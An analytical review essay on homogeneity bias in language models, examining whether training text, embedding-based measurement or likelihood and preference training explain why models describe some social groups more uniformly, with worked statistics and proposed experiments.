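The simplest way for training text to narrow a model's picture of a group is to contain too little about it. Suppose that two groups have the same 100 kinds of life story, all equally common, and that a collection of text includes 1,000 stories about one group and 50 about the other. The expected number of kinds that appear at least once among n stories is

100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

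This gives nearly all 100 kinds for the first group but only about 40 for the second. A model could therefore learn a narrower picture of the second group even if every writer was fair. However, scarcity is a weak explanation for how models portray women, who appear in a great deal of text. A model may also fill gaps in what it has learned about one group by using stories about other groups.

Writers may also describe some groups in a more limited way. Lin and Li contrast "She daydreams about being a doctor" with "He pursues his dream of being a doctor", where the choice of verb makes the woman's ambition seem less serious. Models learn such associations from how words occur together. Lee and colleagues cite work by Lucy and Bamman in which GPT-3's stories about feminine characters dealt with family, emotions and body parts, and its stories about masculine characters with politics, war, sports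 and crime. These are stereotypes, but they do not show that either set of stories was more uniform, because a stereotype makes a group's portrayal more homogeneous only if it displaces other material.

If outsiders write most of the text about a group, the out-group homogeneity effect could also enter the training data, even if status played no part. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* reported that models' answers sometimes resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' own answers.

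Models can also inherit the bias through markedness, the habit of naming an identity only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a character is Black but leave a White character's race unstated. A model therefore learns much of what it knows about White people from texts that never use the word "White". Texts that do name a race are more likely to be about race, which could be why the label "African American" prompts stories of hardship.

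But markedness alone makes the wrong prediction for the ChatGPT experiment, whose prompts named White Americans too. Suppose a tenth of the texts about each group deal with race, and writers always name the race of Black people but name the race of White people only in those texts. Then all the texts labelled "White" are about race, but only a tenth of those labelled "Black" are, so the stories about White Americans should be more repetitive. They often mentioned privilege, but they were more varied overall. Markedness can explain this only with the extra assumption that the model also connects the label "White" with texts about people whose race isn't mentioned. This is plausible, since names and places give clues to race.

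### *Marked Personas* and *CoMPosT*

Two papers from 2023 developed ways to measure these patterns in models' output. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people, using prompts such as the one about an Asian woman that Lee and colleagues later quoted. They then looked for words that distinguished descriptions of a marked group from those of an unmarked group (White people or men). They compared each word's odds of appearing in the two sets of texts, adjusting for how common the word was in general, and kept words whose odds differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. For Black women, a word had to distinguish the descriptions both from those of White people and from those of men.

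This method does not require a prepared list of stereotypes. It picked out words about appearance for Asian women and words about strength and resilience for Black women. Many of the words were flattering, so a search for negative language would have missed them. The models also used more racial stereotypes than people did in response to the same prompts. This counts against the simplest version of the inheritance view, in which a model just reproduces the stereotypes in human writing. It does not rule out inheritance, because training data contain much more than self-descriptions, and some of that other text may be more stereotyped.

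In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang measured caricature in simulated answers. They first tested whether a classifier could distinguish answers written under a persona from answers written for an unspecified person. They then used embeddings to measure exaggeration, placing the answers on a line between the defining features of the topic and those of the persona to see how far they leaned towards the persona. For example, an answer about cooking would count as a caricature if it was distinguishable and was more about the speaker's ethnicity than about food. GPT-4's answers were especially prone to caricature when the persona belonged to a political or marginalised group and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

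Neither method directly measures how alike a group's texts are, because a hundred descriptions could share a few distinctive words and differ in everything else. Lee and colleagues compare the earlier measure, which captures how far descriptions focus on a group's defining characteristics, to psychologists' measures of stereotype endorsement. They compare their own embedding measure to judgements of similarity.

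ChatGPT resembles people on one of these measures but not the other, at least if the students in Colorado are representative of the people who wrote the training data. The students saw White people as more varied, which fits the ChatGPT result. But they also saw White people as more stereotypical, whereas ChatGPT used its stock themes of hardship far more often for minority groups.

### Testing whether the training text is the cause

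Even a closer match would not show that the two patterns have the same cause. Lee (2025) points out in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* that the idea of in-groups and out-groups applies less well to models. A model has no racial group of its own to know well and no boss whose behavior it needs to watch, so familiarity and dependence could affect it only through what people wrote.

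Scarcity could produce the same gap even if people did not tend to see subordinate groups as alike. So could post-training, which might teach a model to treat a request about a minority group as sensitive and answer it with a safe story about resilience. ChatGPT's refusals in the 2024 experiment, which mostly concerned African Americans, are consistent with such caution.

Hu and colleagues found a different bias, in-group favouritism, in base models, where it cannot have come from post-training. This is some evidence for inheritance. The reversed race gap in the photograph experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that models absorbed a general belief that Black people are more alike. A narrower version of the view, in which models learn what usually follows a label such as "African American", fits both results better.

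Researchers could start by sampling passages about each group from the training text, calculating their pairwise similarity, and comparing the gaps between groups with those in the model's own writing. This is possible for the OLMo models, which Lutz and colleagues tested, because their training data is public. The comparison would put V₂ and V₃ on roughly the same scale. It would not show what caused the model's gap, because groups that are covered more narrowly may also be covered less, or have their identity named more often.

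To separate these causes, researchers would have to change how the training text represents a group and keep everything else the same. No such experiment appears to have been published. It would be feasible with small models, which can learn to write short, simple stories. The researchers could invent two groups, so that neither the model nor the encoder had earlier associations with them, and add their members to an otherwise identical collection of stories. They would separately vary the number of stories about each group and the number of different plots in them. In another version, they would keep both numbers equal for the two groups and change only how often the stories named the group.

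Each version would need several training runs with different random starting points. Each run would count as one independent observation, no matter how many stories its model wrote, just as Guinote and colleagues based their statistics on ten sessions rather than 80 students. The researchers would test the models before and after identical post-training.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
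| A gap appears when one group has fewer stories with equally varied plots | Scarcity is enough to cause the bias |
| A gap appears when one group has equally many stories with fewer plots | Models inherit narrow descriptions |
| A gap appears when only the naming of the group differs | Markedness can cause the bias |
| The model's gap is larger than the gap in its training stories | Training amplifies differences in the text |
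| A gap appears only after post-training | Post-training can create or reveal the bias |

If no version produced a gap, the inheritance view would be much less convincing, although larger models might behave differently. If narrow descriptions produced a gap, the experiment would show that such text can cause homogeneity bias, but not that it caused the bias in ChatGPT. To find that out, researchers would have to take a model that already shows the bias, retrain it from scratch on more varied text about the real groups, and see whether the gap shrank.

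## The view that the gap comes from the measure and the wording

Human writing can explain homogeneity bias only if the model's texts really are more alike for some groups. The gap might instead come from the encoder that scores the texts, or from the exact wording of the prompt. Lee and Lai, two of the three researchers behind the ChatGPT experiment, raised this doubt the same year in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*. They looked for the gap without using encoders, found no consistent one, and suggested that the earlier result may have reflected a bias in the encoders.

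### One-word answers instead of stories

Lee and Lai had GPT-4 complete sentences about 18 everyday activities, such as playing a sport, commuting and shopping, with a single word or expression. They used 15 first names to indicate each of the eight groups and collected 50 answers per name, or 6,000 answers per activity.

The direction of the gap depended on the activity, although the researchers had expected subordinate groups to have a lower probability of differentiation on every one. Answers about women were less varied than answers about men for going online (0.37 against 0.55) and shopping (0.30 against 0.55), but more varied for sports (0.75 against 0.66) and commuting (0.34 against 0.14). The averages were 0.53 for men and 0.51 for women. In the comparison between White and African Americans, the gap went one way on eight activities and the other way on ten. None of the three racial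 comparisons showed an overall difference.

Four further studies each changed one feature of the first. The table gives the average probability of differentiation over the 18 prompts in each.

| Change from the first study | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Group labels instead of names | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
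| General prompts, such as "likes to" | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| "Individual" instead of "person" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Only the study with group labels resembles the ChatGPT result at all, and only for Asian and Hispanic Americans. GPT-4 named the same sport almost every time for Hispanic Americans (0.01) but a range of sports for White Americans (0.65). But the overall gaps for Asian and Hispanic Americans were not statistically significant, though the Asian one came close. Black Americans had the largest gap in ChatGPT's texts but no gap in this study.

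The general prompts produced the only consistent gender gap. Answers about men were more varied on 17 of the 18 prompts, though by only 0.03 on average. Because every prompt used the same names, an unusual set of names could have pushed many of the results in the same direction.

### How unstable the one-word results are

Lee and Lai call the bias brittle. I², the share of the variation between effects that exceeds what chance would produce, was above 99.8 per cent in every comparison in the first study. After "person" was changed to "individual", only 7 of 72 effects counted as replicated, when about 60 should have.

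Both figures exaggerate the instability. To estimate the uncertainty for each group, the researchers resampled the names 1,000 times. They then calculated Cohen's d, normally a gap divided by the standard deviation of individual observations, as if the 1,000 resampled values were observations. The reported statistics fit this reading, since each t-value is almost exactly d × √500. But the spread of resampled values is a standard error, which makes d very large even for small gaps. Because both groups have an error, the usual test statistic is

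z = d / √2

A gap can therefore be distinguished from chance at the 5 per cent level only if d is above about 2.8 or below about −2.8. Eight of the 18 gender gaps in the first study meet this threshold, with women's answers less varied in four and men's in the other four. With the corrected standard errors, I² for gender falls from 99.94 to roughly 89 per cent. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the activity, but chance accounts for more of the variation than the paper suggests.

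The one-word change also changed the results less than the count of replications suggests. Ten of the 18 gender gaps moved by 0.04 or less, and the gaps before and after the change correlate at about 0.55. Some of the other gaps changed a lot. For going online, answers about women went from 0.18 less varied than answers about men to 0.09 more varied.

These studies changed the output along with the measure, so they don't show that encoders created the original gap. A single word has no plot or sentence structure that could be repetitive. Some prompts also left little room for a gap. When GPT-4 completed "plans to", for example, the probability of differentiation was 0.12 for Asian names and at most 0.03 for the others. Lee and Lai acknowledge that the bias may appear in the style of longer texts, or in the topics of texts when the prompt leaves the topic open. Names were also a weak signal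 of race in the comparison of demographic cues described earlier, where they hardly separated Black and White identities.

The topic analysis of the original ChatGPT texts, which didn't depend on an encoder, found no wider range of topics in the texts about White people. So the claim that those texts were more varied overall depends on embeddings.

### How an encoder can create a gap

Suppose that an encoder represents each story as the sum of two vectors. One, c, has length 1 and captures the story's content. The other has length a and is identical for every story about the same group, at right angles to the content. The cosine between stories i and j is then

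cos = (c_i · c_j + a²) / (1 + a²)

If two groups' stories are equally varied in content, with an average content cosine of 0.40 within each group, a group with a = 0 scores 0.40 and a group with a = 0.5 scores 0.52. The second group looks more homogeneous even though the content of its stories varies just as much.

Repeated words are one possible source of such a shared component. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders with sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a text that reused most of the original's words but meant something else. An encoder succeeded if it placed the original and the paraphrase closest together. Models trained to judge similarity were nearly perfect when the misleading text changed a named entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a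 relation, such as who did what to whom. Two stories that both contain "African American woman" might therefore get a higher similarity score than their plots justify.

When Lee and colleagues deleted identity words, the most obvious source of repetition, the race gaps barely changed. But this leaves in other words that often go with an identity, such as "heritage" or "ancestors". It is also debatable whether counting such repetition as similarity is an error. A reader who sees "heritage" in every story about one group would reasonably call those stories repetitive, even if their plots differ.

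An encoder may also have learned to treat a group as uniform, which was Lee and Lai's main worry. Using several encoders helps if they have different faults. The race gap appeared in all seven settings of the ChatGPT experiment, so a fault in one encoder is an unlikely cause. However, encoders learn from overlapping collections of human writing and could share the same bias.

Encoders can also crowd all texts into a small region of the embedding space. Ren, Sun and Liang, in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that current encoders add a nearly identical vector to every sentence. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the encoder DeBERTa-v3, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with all-mpnet-base-v2. Crowding raises every group's similarity score, but it creates a gap between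 groups only if some groups' texts lie closer than others' to the direction that texts crowd around.

Differences in length can have that effect. The Reddit study cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, so the authors and subjects stayed constant. As the length rose from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa-v3 and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. Length is therefore an unlikely cause of the ChatGPT race gaps, which were largest with all-mpnet-base-v2.

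### Checks on the encoder

Subtracting the average embedding from every text is a common remedy for crowding, but analysts usually then rescale the vectors to length 1, and *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* reports that this rescaling can reverse a genuine effect. The paper recommends comparing only texts of similar length instead. It also proposes a placebo test, in which the analyst replaces each text with a random one of about the same length and measures the gap again. If the gap remains, length alone is enough to produce it. In the Reddit data, the placebo reproduced 81 per cent of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal users.

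Another check is to measure similarity without embeddings. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) studied a different gap, between how similar one model's answers are to each other and how similar different people's answers are, in 13 languages. The gap appeared with a second encoder in 285 of 299 combinations of model and language. The researchers then counted the four-character sequences that two answers shared. On this measure, the gap ran in the same direction as with embeddings in 97.7 per cent of the combinations, and capping every answer at 500 characters made little difference. No one appears to have published comparable checks for the race gap.

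When word overlap and embeddings disagree, the embeddings may be right. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* measured how similar different models' answers are, with a high score meaning that they are nearly as similar as answers from a single model. The score was 0.905 with embeddings but 0.341 and 0.505 with two measures of shared wording, because the models expressed similar ideas in different words. A model could also vary its wording while repeating similar ideas about one social group, and counting shared words would miss that similarity.

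### Equal uncertainty about the next word

Lee and Jeon (2025) looked for the bias in models' next-token probabilities. They had six models write stories about Black and White men and women. By cosine similarity, five models showed the race gap and five showed the gender gap. Next-token entropy hardly differed between groups, though it should have been lower for subordinate groups if the models were simply more certain about what to write for them.

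The chain rule of entropy explains how both results can be true. The entropy of a whole text T is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it:

H(T) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

If two groups' stories have the same length and the same average uncertainty per token, their total entropy is the same. But that total covers every kind of variation, including the choice of plot and the choice between "glad" and "happy". If M is the plot, and the text determines the plot, the total also splits into

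H(T) = H(M) + H(T | M)

Suppose a model has four equally likely stories for each of two groups, so token entropy is 2 bits for both. The first group's stories have four different plots, so all the entropy comes from plot. The second group's stories are four versions of one plot, so all of it comes from wording. A good encoder would give the second group's stories higher similarity scores, even though token entropy is the same for both groups.

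A small difference per token can also add up. Over a story of 50 tokens, a gap of 0.02 bits per token comes to 1 bit. If the whole gap were in the plot, one group's stories would effectively have half as many plots as the other's.

Lee and Jeon's result is evidence against the idea that models are much more certain of each next word when writing about subordinate groups. It doesn't show whether the encoder causes the gap in cosine similarity. Token entropy could be equal while cosine similarity differs because stories about subordinate groups have less varied plots but more varied wording, or because the stories are equally varied and the encoder is biased.

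### Changing the temperature

Sampling settings are another part of the measurement that might produce a gap. Lee tested this by changing GPT-4o mini's temperature and top-p separately. The model wrote 50 stories per face at each setting, using computer-generated faces of 15 fictional men and 15 fictional women, each with a Black and a White version. Lee measured how similar the stories were with all-mpnet-base-v2. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, with positive values where stories about Black people or women were more alike.

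| Setting | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.052 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.057 | 0.26 |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top-p 1 (default) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The two default rows have the same settings, so comparing them shows how much results vary between runs. The gender gap is 0.43 both times. The race gap is 0.25 in one run and 0.16 in the other, a difference of 0.09, although the paper gives each figure a standard error of only 0.0018. As in the ChatGPT experiment, the calculation treats overlapping pairs of texts as separate observations. The race gaps at temperatures 1.5 and 2 are smaller than the difference between the two default runs, so the apparent reversal may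 be due to chance. The decline in the race gap from about 0.3 at low temperatures to about zero at high ones is more credible.

The texts generated at temperature 2 may also no longer be stories, because unlikely tokens can together account for most of the probability. As an extreme example, suppose that a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 10,000 others. That token's probability falls to about 0.17 at a temperature of 1.5 and to 0.03 at 2. Real models spread the remaining probability less evenly, but a few badly chosen words can still make a 50-word story incoherent.

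Lee's results contain a sign of this. Similarity fell, as expected, as the temperature rose to 1.5, but it increased again at 2. Extra randomness should not make coherent stories more alike, but an encoder might well place garbled texts close together. Lee does not report checking whether the texts were readable. The number of pairs analysed implies that about 99 per cent of the texts generated at temperature 2 were kept, so any garbled ones were probably included. The figures for that setting are therefore weak evidence about how the model portrays any group.

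Lowering top-p also shrank the race gap, even though it makes output less random. Both results therefore don't fit a simple rule that more randomness means less bias. The gender gap appeared at all ten settings, so sampling is unlikely to explain it. But because the same encoder scored every story, these results cannot show whether it contributed to either gap.

### "White American" as an unusual label

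A more specific objection concerns the wording of the original prompts. "White American man" is an unusual label, whereas "African American man" is common, because writers tend to leave race unstated when a person is White, a pattern called markedness. Lee and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the true gap should be larger than they measured, since an explicit label should make the stories about White people less varied.

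The reply works only if the label narrows what the model writes. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* found that responses for Caucasian personas were among the closest to responses with no stated identity, which suggests that such a label may change little. An odd label could even add variety. Suppose half of the stories about White Americans deal with privilege and half are ordinary, and the average similarity is 0.6 between stories of the same kind and 0.3 between stories of different kinds. The overall average is then about 0.45, compared with 0.6 for a group whose stories are all of one kind, so the label would make the gap look larger than it is. ChatGPT's stories about White men often mention privilege, which is consistent with such a mixture.

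Adding a prompt about "an American man", with no race stated, would help decide between these possibilities. If those stories were more varied than those about a "White American man", the racial label would be reducing variety, as Lee and colleagues assume. If they were less varied, the label would be adding variety, and the published gap would come partly from the wording.

### Separating the model from the encoder

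The encoder's contribution could be measured by swapping the labels after the model has written its stories. Let S(g, l) be the average similarity of the stories written about group g when their identity words are those of group l. For Black (B) and White (W) Americans, the observed gap is

S(B, B) − S(W, W) = [S(B, B) − S(B, W)] + [S(B, W) − S(W, W)]

The first bracket compares the same stories under two labels, so any difference comes from how the encoder responds to the labels. The second compares different stories under the same label, so it reflects what the model wrote, as this encoder scores it. The analysis should also give White stories Black labels, because the encoder's response to a label may depend on the story. "African American" is easy to swap, but names, Spanish words and plots about discrimination are harder. Stories that make no sense after the swap would need separate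 treatment.

The second bracket still relies on an encoder, so the test also needs a measure without one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got such a measure by having a language model read 750 metaphors about time and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. By contrast, one method of clustering embeddings found 22 to 41 clusters for each of the 12 topics in the study. Similarity scores were also hard to interpret by themselves, because between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas scored above 0.8, which earlier research had treated as a sign of convergence.

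Researchers could remove every sign of identity from stories about social groups, then have readers record each main character's goal, the obstacle and the ending. Humans should do at least some of the reading, because a language model might share the bias being tested. The researchers would then calculate the probability of differentiation for each feature and resample whole stories to estimate the uncertainty.

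If swapping the labels removed most of the gap and readers found equally varied plots, the encoder would probably be the cause. If readers found fewer kinds of plot in the stories about Black Americans, the bias would be in the model's writing. The researchers could then repeat the test with several dozen rewordings of each prompt, using names as well as labels, to see how much the result depends on the wording.

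## The view that training narrows every group

A third view is that the way developers train language models reduces the variety in what the models write about everyone, whereas the inheritance and measurement views try to explain a difference between groups. The loss of variety may still harm some groups more than others. A model that gives the same few answers for every persona misrepresents White men too, but people don't usually think of White men as all alike. When it gives uniform answers for a group that people already see as uniform, it reinforces a prejudice.

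Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson make this argument in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, the comparison of four models with human participants mentioned earlier. They also argue that the flattening comes from training models to predict likely text, and that newer models trained the same way will flatten groups too. Their data provide much stronger evidence that the flattening occurs than that this training causes it.

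### What 3,200 people wrote

The researchers recruited 200 people for each of 16 identities. These covered race (Black, White and Asian), gender (women, men and non-binary people), race combined with gender (Black men, Black women, White men and White women), three generations, and disability (attention deficit disorder, impaired vision and none). For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves, and 100 people from outside the group answered as they imagined a member would.

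In July and August 2023, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. A typical prompt was "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America", and each model gave 100 answers per identity and question. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others covered political topics on which the groups tend to disagree, such as immigration and gun regulation, or set small tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive. All answers were free text, and the researchers deleted phrases such as "as a woman" before comparing them.

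The researchers measured variety in four ways: the share of unusual words and phrases, the average distance between embeddings, the total variance of the embeddings, and how many points on a five-point scale 100 answers covered. The models' answers were less varied than group members' answers for nearly every identity, model and measure. For example, when asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Some human participants wrote that they use more than one set of pronouns, or that other people dispute who counts as non-binary.

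The five-point measure is the weakest of the four because it is the only one for which participants placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed most of the models' answers. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged 32 of the 800 to be machine-written. Such answers would make people look less varied than they are, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

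The researchers also tested whether each model answer was closer to what members of the group wrote or to what outsiders wrote when imitating them. In one of these answers, a model asked for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration began by saying that it could not see the border. Six measures of closeness on four models gave 24 comparisons per persona for the question about life in America. The White persona was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them, the persona with impaired vision in 18 and the non-binary persona in 16. On the two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per persona, the non-binary persona was closer to the imitations in 32, and the personas for impaired vision, Generation Z and women in 26 or 27 each.

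These counts are weak evidence because the six measures all score the same answers. In many cases the members and the outsiders also wrote much the same things, so it means little that the model's answers were closer to one set than the other. But the result for the White persona indicates that a group need not have low status to be misportrayed in this way. The researchers suggest that White people rarely comment on being White, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision may instead be affected because others often write about them.

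If the problem is that group labels appear mostly in other people's writing, names might work better, since an author's name often accompanies the author's own writing. The researchers tested names such as Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. Names usually moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, although Llama-2 was an exception for Black men. They helped less for White personas. In the comparison of demographic cues described earlier, names hardly separated Black from White identities, so a name may help simply by not triggering a stereotype, rather than by leading the model to draw on Black authors' writing.

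Raising the temperature did not solve the flattening. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced more unusual phrases than people did, but only because its text had stopped making sense, and it was still less varied than people on the other three measures. A further test found that demographic personas are not needed when the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas. Random personas with details such as a pet's name or a favourite meal usually gave the widest range, and star signs and personality types did well on Wizard Vicuna.

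### Why likelihood training is not enough

Wang and colleagues explain the flattening by the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. They argue that cross-entropy loss rewards a model for producing the more likely answer and so discourages a wide range of answers. This misdescribes what the loss rewards. Suppose that answer i follows a prompt in a share p_i of the training text, and that the model gives it a probability q_i. The average loss is

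L = −Σ p_i ln q_i = H(p) + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot change. The second is never negative and equals zero only when every q_i equals p_i. The loss is therefore smallest when the model reproduces the variety in the text exactly.

If 60 per cent of writers say A and 40 per cent say B, a model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.98 and 0.02 has an average loss of 1.58, because its loss is large whenever a writer says B. A model that gave B no probability at all would have an infinite loss. This kind of training therefore penalises a model severely for dropping minority answers.

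Likelihood training can still lead to flat portrayals in other ways. The training text may be less varied than the population, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would also be less varied. The software that draws samples may discard unlikely words. There may also be too little text about a group, as described earlier.

However, limited data does not always make a model less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested this with artificial languages whose true variety was known, fitting 10,000 small models to each language, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. The fitted models could be less or more varied than the language, depending on the amount of data and on what the model had learned before.

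Wizard Vicuna Uncensored is weak evidence for the claim about likelihood. Wang and colleagues included it because its developers had removed moralising answers from its training examples, and its portrayals of groups were also flat. This shows that a model can flatten groups without the kind of safety training that OpenAI gives its models. But its developers had still fine-tuned it on example answers to instructions, and a model that faithfully copies a narrow set of examples will be narrow. Only a comparison with the underlying Llama model could separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, and the study did not include one.

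### How preference training sharpens a distribution

Preference training, the part of post-training that uses people's choices between answers, has a different objective, and this one does favour the leading answer. In the standard method, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward r to each answer so that the rewards predict the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

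The next step changes the model's probabilities, π(y) for each answer y, to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

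where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π\*(y))

The remaining sum is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*. The best model is therefore π\*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. The fitted rewards then differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(4.05), which is about 58. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, the trained model answers A about 98 per cent of the time. The probability of differentiation is 0.48 among the raters' own choices and 0.03 among the trained model's answers.

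The table gives the model's final percentage of A answers for other values, always starting from an even split.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51 | 52 | 60 |
| 60% | 60 | 69 | 98 |
| 75% | 75 | 90 | over 99.9 |

The model's answers match the raters' preferences only in the column for β = 1, and only because the reference model was even. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and called the extreme case preference collapse. They also found that the reference model is rarely even. When they generated pairs of answers with two small models, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. An imbalance in the reference model can therefore survive training even when raters are divided.

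The training objective rewards this sharpening. If 60 per cent of users prefer answer A, 40 per cent prefer B, and each user sees only one answer, always giving A satisfies 60 per cent of them. Giving A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise satisfies only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Settling on the popular answer is therefore appropriate for an assistant, but it misleads researchers who use the same model to represent a population, because the model almost never gives the answer that 40 per cent of people prefer.

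Some developers train in rounds, using the result of each round as the next reference model, which strengthens the narrowing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with the same reward have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. Five rounds at a mild β of 0.5 therefore lead to the same 98 per cent as one round at 0.1.

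Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the pressure more reliably than its size. Errors in the reward also matter, because with β at 0.1, an accidental difference of 0.4 between two equally good answers has the same effect as a real 60 per cent preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of reward models, concluded that standard pipelines magnify small quirks in the preference data.

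### A taste for the familiar

Raters may have a typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as a systematic preference for familiar, typical text over novel alternatives. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who identify this bias as a root cause of mode collapse.

Its effect follows from the formula above. Let the reward be the true quality u(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α ln π_ref(y), which uses the reference model's own probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. Then

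π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y) / β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so it cancels. Training then just raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. This is mathematically the same as lowering the temperature to β/(α + β), except that the change applies to whole answers and the user cannot reverse it.

A very weak bias is enough to narrow the model's answers. With α at 0.1, raters choosing between two equally good answers would pick one that is twice as typical only 51.7 per cent of the time. If β is also 0.1, the power is 2. Three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then end up with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the probability of differentiation falls from 0.62 to 0.50. If α is 0.4, with β unchanged, the power is 5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.92 and the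 probability of differentiation falls to 0.15.

This only requires raters to find the usual kind of life story slightly easier to like, even if none of them thinks it is better than other kinds. Unlike the 60–40 example, it doesn't depend on raters disagreeing about quality.

### Models before and after alignment

If this account is right, a model should lose variety during preference training. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested this with five pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters. In each pair, only one model had been aligned, which here means trained on preferences from people or from another AI model. The other had usually been through ordinary instruction tuning.

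The researchers wanted to measure differences between individuals without counting random noise. If everyone in a population flipped a coin to decide whether "fame" is gold or red, two people would disagree half the time, but one person asked twice would also give different answers half the time. That population would contain no real differences of opinion. The researchers therefore asked each of 150 simulated people twice for the colour of each of 199 words, and compared how much each person's answers varied with how much answers varied between people. A larger gap between these two figures means that individuals have more distinct associations.

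Human participants averaged 15.82 on this measure, and no model reached that level. Aligned models scored 0.495 lower on average than their unaligned counterparts (p < 0.001). If both figures are on the same scale, this difference is only about 3 per cent of the human average, so alignment would explain little of the gap between models and people.

The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method used the answers to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of a word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered it by about 0.08, and only a few models without alignment reached the human level. Unlike people, the models generally did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. The researchers wonder whether alignment targets political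 subjects in particular, but they did not test this.

Changing the prompt added more variety than raising the temperature, but demographic personas added less variety than sentences from unrelated Wikipedia articles or similar sentences with their words shuffled. This suggests that the personas gave the models little useful information about how people differ. The models' choices were not always narrow. For the word "skin", some models chose a wider range of tones than people, who mostly chose light ones.

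Other studies differ on which stage of post-training reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark got answers that all meant the same thing. That is not clearly a fault, since the benchmark tests whether models avoid common falsehoods. In contrast to Liu's finding, *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a study in which the loss of variety grew at every stage of post-training.

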